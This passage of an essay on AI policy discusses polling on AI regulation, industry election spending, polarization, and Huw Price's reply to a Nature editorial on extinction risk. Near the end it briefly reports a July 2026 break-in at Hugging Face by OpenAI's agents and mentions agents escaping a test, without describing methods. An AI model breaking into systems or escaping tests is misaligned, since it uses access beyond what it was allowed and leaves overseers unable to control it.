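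When pollsters asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters in the election put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Yet AI came last among their reasons for voting, so a ranking of issues would miss their support for a crackdown. A politician could conclude that voters would accept AI regulation, but would have little reason to fear losing an election for failing to regulate.

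The industry has spent money on elections rather than relying on voters to stay uninterested. Mills describes Leading the Future, a political network funded by technology investors and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025 and supported candidates from both parties. Spending on that scale attracts attention, but it may still work best while voters care little about AI, because a candidate who accepts the money then loses few votes.

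Supporters of regulation had not agreed on how to respond to the public's unease. At an event Mills reported on, Mamo admitted there was no robust set of answers to workers' fears about losing their jobs. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, wanted a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before release. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had become visible but not all the policies were ready.

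### Whether more awareness would produce safeguards

The Existential Risk Observatory believes that greater public awareness of the danger from AI makes effective safeguards, including American or global regulation, considerably more likely. It reports that people who are aware of the danger often support far-reaching rules, such as a government-imposed pause. Part of its case is plausible on any theory of how public attention affects policy, because politicians will not expect credit for reducing a danger that nobody has heard of, and officials and legislators, like the rest of the public, may not have thought about it.

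But support for rules is already common. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and the Observatory itself finds that some people who are unaware of the danger support strict regulation. They just don't treat AI as a priority. In the poll that Jain describes, voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than others to rank AI among their top issues. If that holds more widely, doubling awareness would put little extra pressure on politicians.

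Public awareness of AI has risen since 2023, and in that time governments have passed some rules, blocked others and reversed one of the most important. There have been too few decisions, with too many other influences on each, to estimate how much difference awareness made. Awareness could also matter later, if an incident creates an opportunity for new policy and people need to understand quickly what has happened.

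### Whether attention would divide people

More attention can also make a problem harder to solve. During COVID-19, Democrats and Republicans came to disagree about how serious the virus was and then about masks, closures and vaccines. Sharma and colleagues argue that in many societies the pandemic turned indifference to public-health measures into active resistance. According to Truthout's *Underfunding Public Health Is a Decision to Let People Die*, at least 26 American states passed laws that limited public-health powers, for instance by making it harder to close businesses or require masks. The burst of attention therefore left some states with less legal power to respond to a pandemic than they had before COVID-19.

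During COVID-19, people were reacting to the closure of schools and workplaces, sometimes for months, as well as to the attention the crisis received. Few proposed AI rules would impose anything similar on ordinary people, so the reaction to COVID-19 does not by itself show that AI is better handled quietly by experts. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the event Mills reports that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the areas that voted to restrict data centres.

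An issue can divide political parties even when it gets little public attention. Climate change divides the American parties as sharply as almost any subject, although hardly anyone names it as the country's main problem. Worry about AI has also begun to split along political lines, while public attention to it remains low. If parties take sides anyway, keeping AI out of public debate would give up the benefits of attention without avoiding polarization.

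### Whether extinction already gets too much attention

Some critics think the public hears too much about extinction risk from AI. The journal *Nature* argued in a June 2023 editorial that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already doing harm. It described stories about extinction as fearmongering, and said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

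The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The title refers to a rule of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price compares the editors to the NASA officials who dismissed engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 with seven people aboard. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while engineers put the chance at about one in 100.

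For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk, at about one serious accident in ten million flights. Even a chance that small, applied to everyone alive, comes to hundreds of expected deaths:

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800

The comparison is incomplete because aviation's figure is per flight, and Price doesn't say what the equivalent of a flight is for AI. It could be a year, a new model or the whole technology. The choice hardly matters, though, because the disputed estimates are so much higher. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is more than a million times one in ten million.

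Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI catastrophe. He replies that safety decisions usually rest on experts' rough judgements, and that waiting for better numbers is itself a choice. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could forbid anything by describing a terrible enough result. Price accepts that this is a problem in principle but says it doesn't arise here, because AI experts give probabilities that are far from tiny.

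Price's argument shows that the danger shouldn't be dismissed without examination. He acknowledges that leading scientists disagree, but he holds that the two sides don't bear an equal burden of proof, since wrongly ignoring an extinction risk would do far more harm than wrongly investigating one. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't determine how many newspaper articles or how much of a regulator's budget the risk should get, which was part of *Nature*'s complaint.

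The complaint about distraction has limited support. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that individuals were distracted. Biden's order, which followed months of talk about extinction, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits *Nature*'s worry better, since three of its four discussions of risks were about catastrophic ones. The British government said that other bodies were already dealing with the other risks.

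Price thinks regulators should deal with both kinds of harm together. Some safeguards would serve both. Outside testing before an AI system is released, for example, could check whether it discriminates and whether it helps people make weapons, although the tests would differ.

### Waiting for a disaster

There is some historical support for Kobe Yank-Jacobs's worry that only a crisis will make AI a priority. Rules on oil tankers, aircraft security and pandemics all became stricter after something had gone wrong. If AI follows the same course, a serious incident would make new laws easier to pass for a time, and the best preparation would be to draft good ones beforehand.

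Learning from a disaster doesn't help if the first one can't be undone. A government can learn from an oil spill, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. A disaster that people survived could also be permanent if they lost control of AI systems and could not regain it.

Past policy gives some hope that governments can act without a large disaster. Bird flu had harmed nobody in the United States when Congress paid for pandemic planning in 2005, and SARS was a small outbreak compared with what came later. Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that only reveal the possibility of harm. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 meets most of that definition, because it was sudden, rare and alarming to people who understood it. But its direct victim was a company that most voters had probably never heard of, and Gallup's figure for technology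 didn't change.

Even a useful warning can lead to policy that is too narrow. Sharma and colleagues caution against preparing only for another coronavirus, because they expect influenza to kill about twice as many people on average. Lawmakers who respond to one AI incident could similarly write rules against only that failure, such as agents escaping a test, and not address other ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

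A more basic problem with rules that take effect only after harm is that no court could enforce them after an extinction, though the prospect of paying damages may make a company more careful beforehand. Persily said that existing liability law could deal with some of AI's specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk, and suggested testing before release and reporting of incidents instead. Governments would have to require these measures while the danger is still hypothetical and few voters are asking for them.
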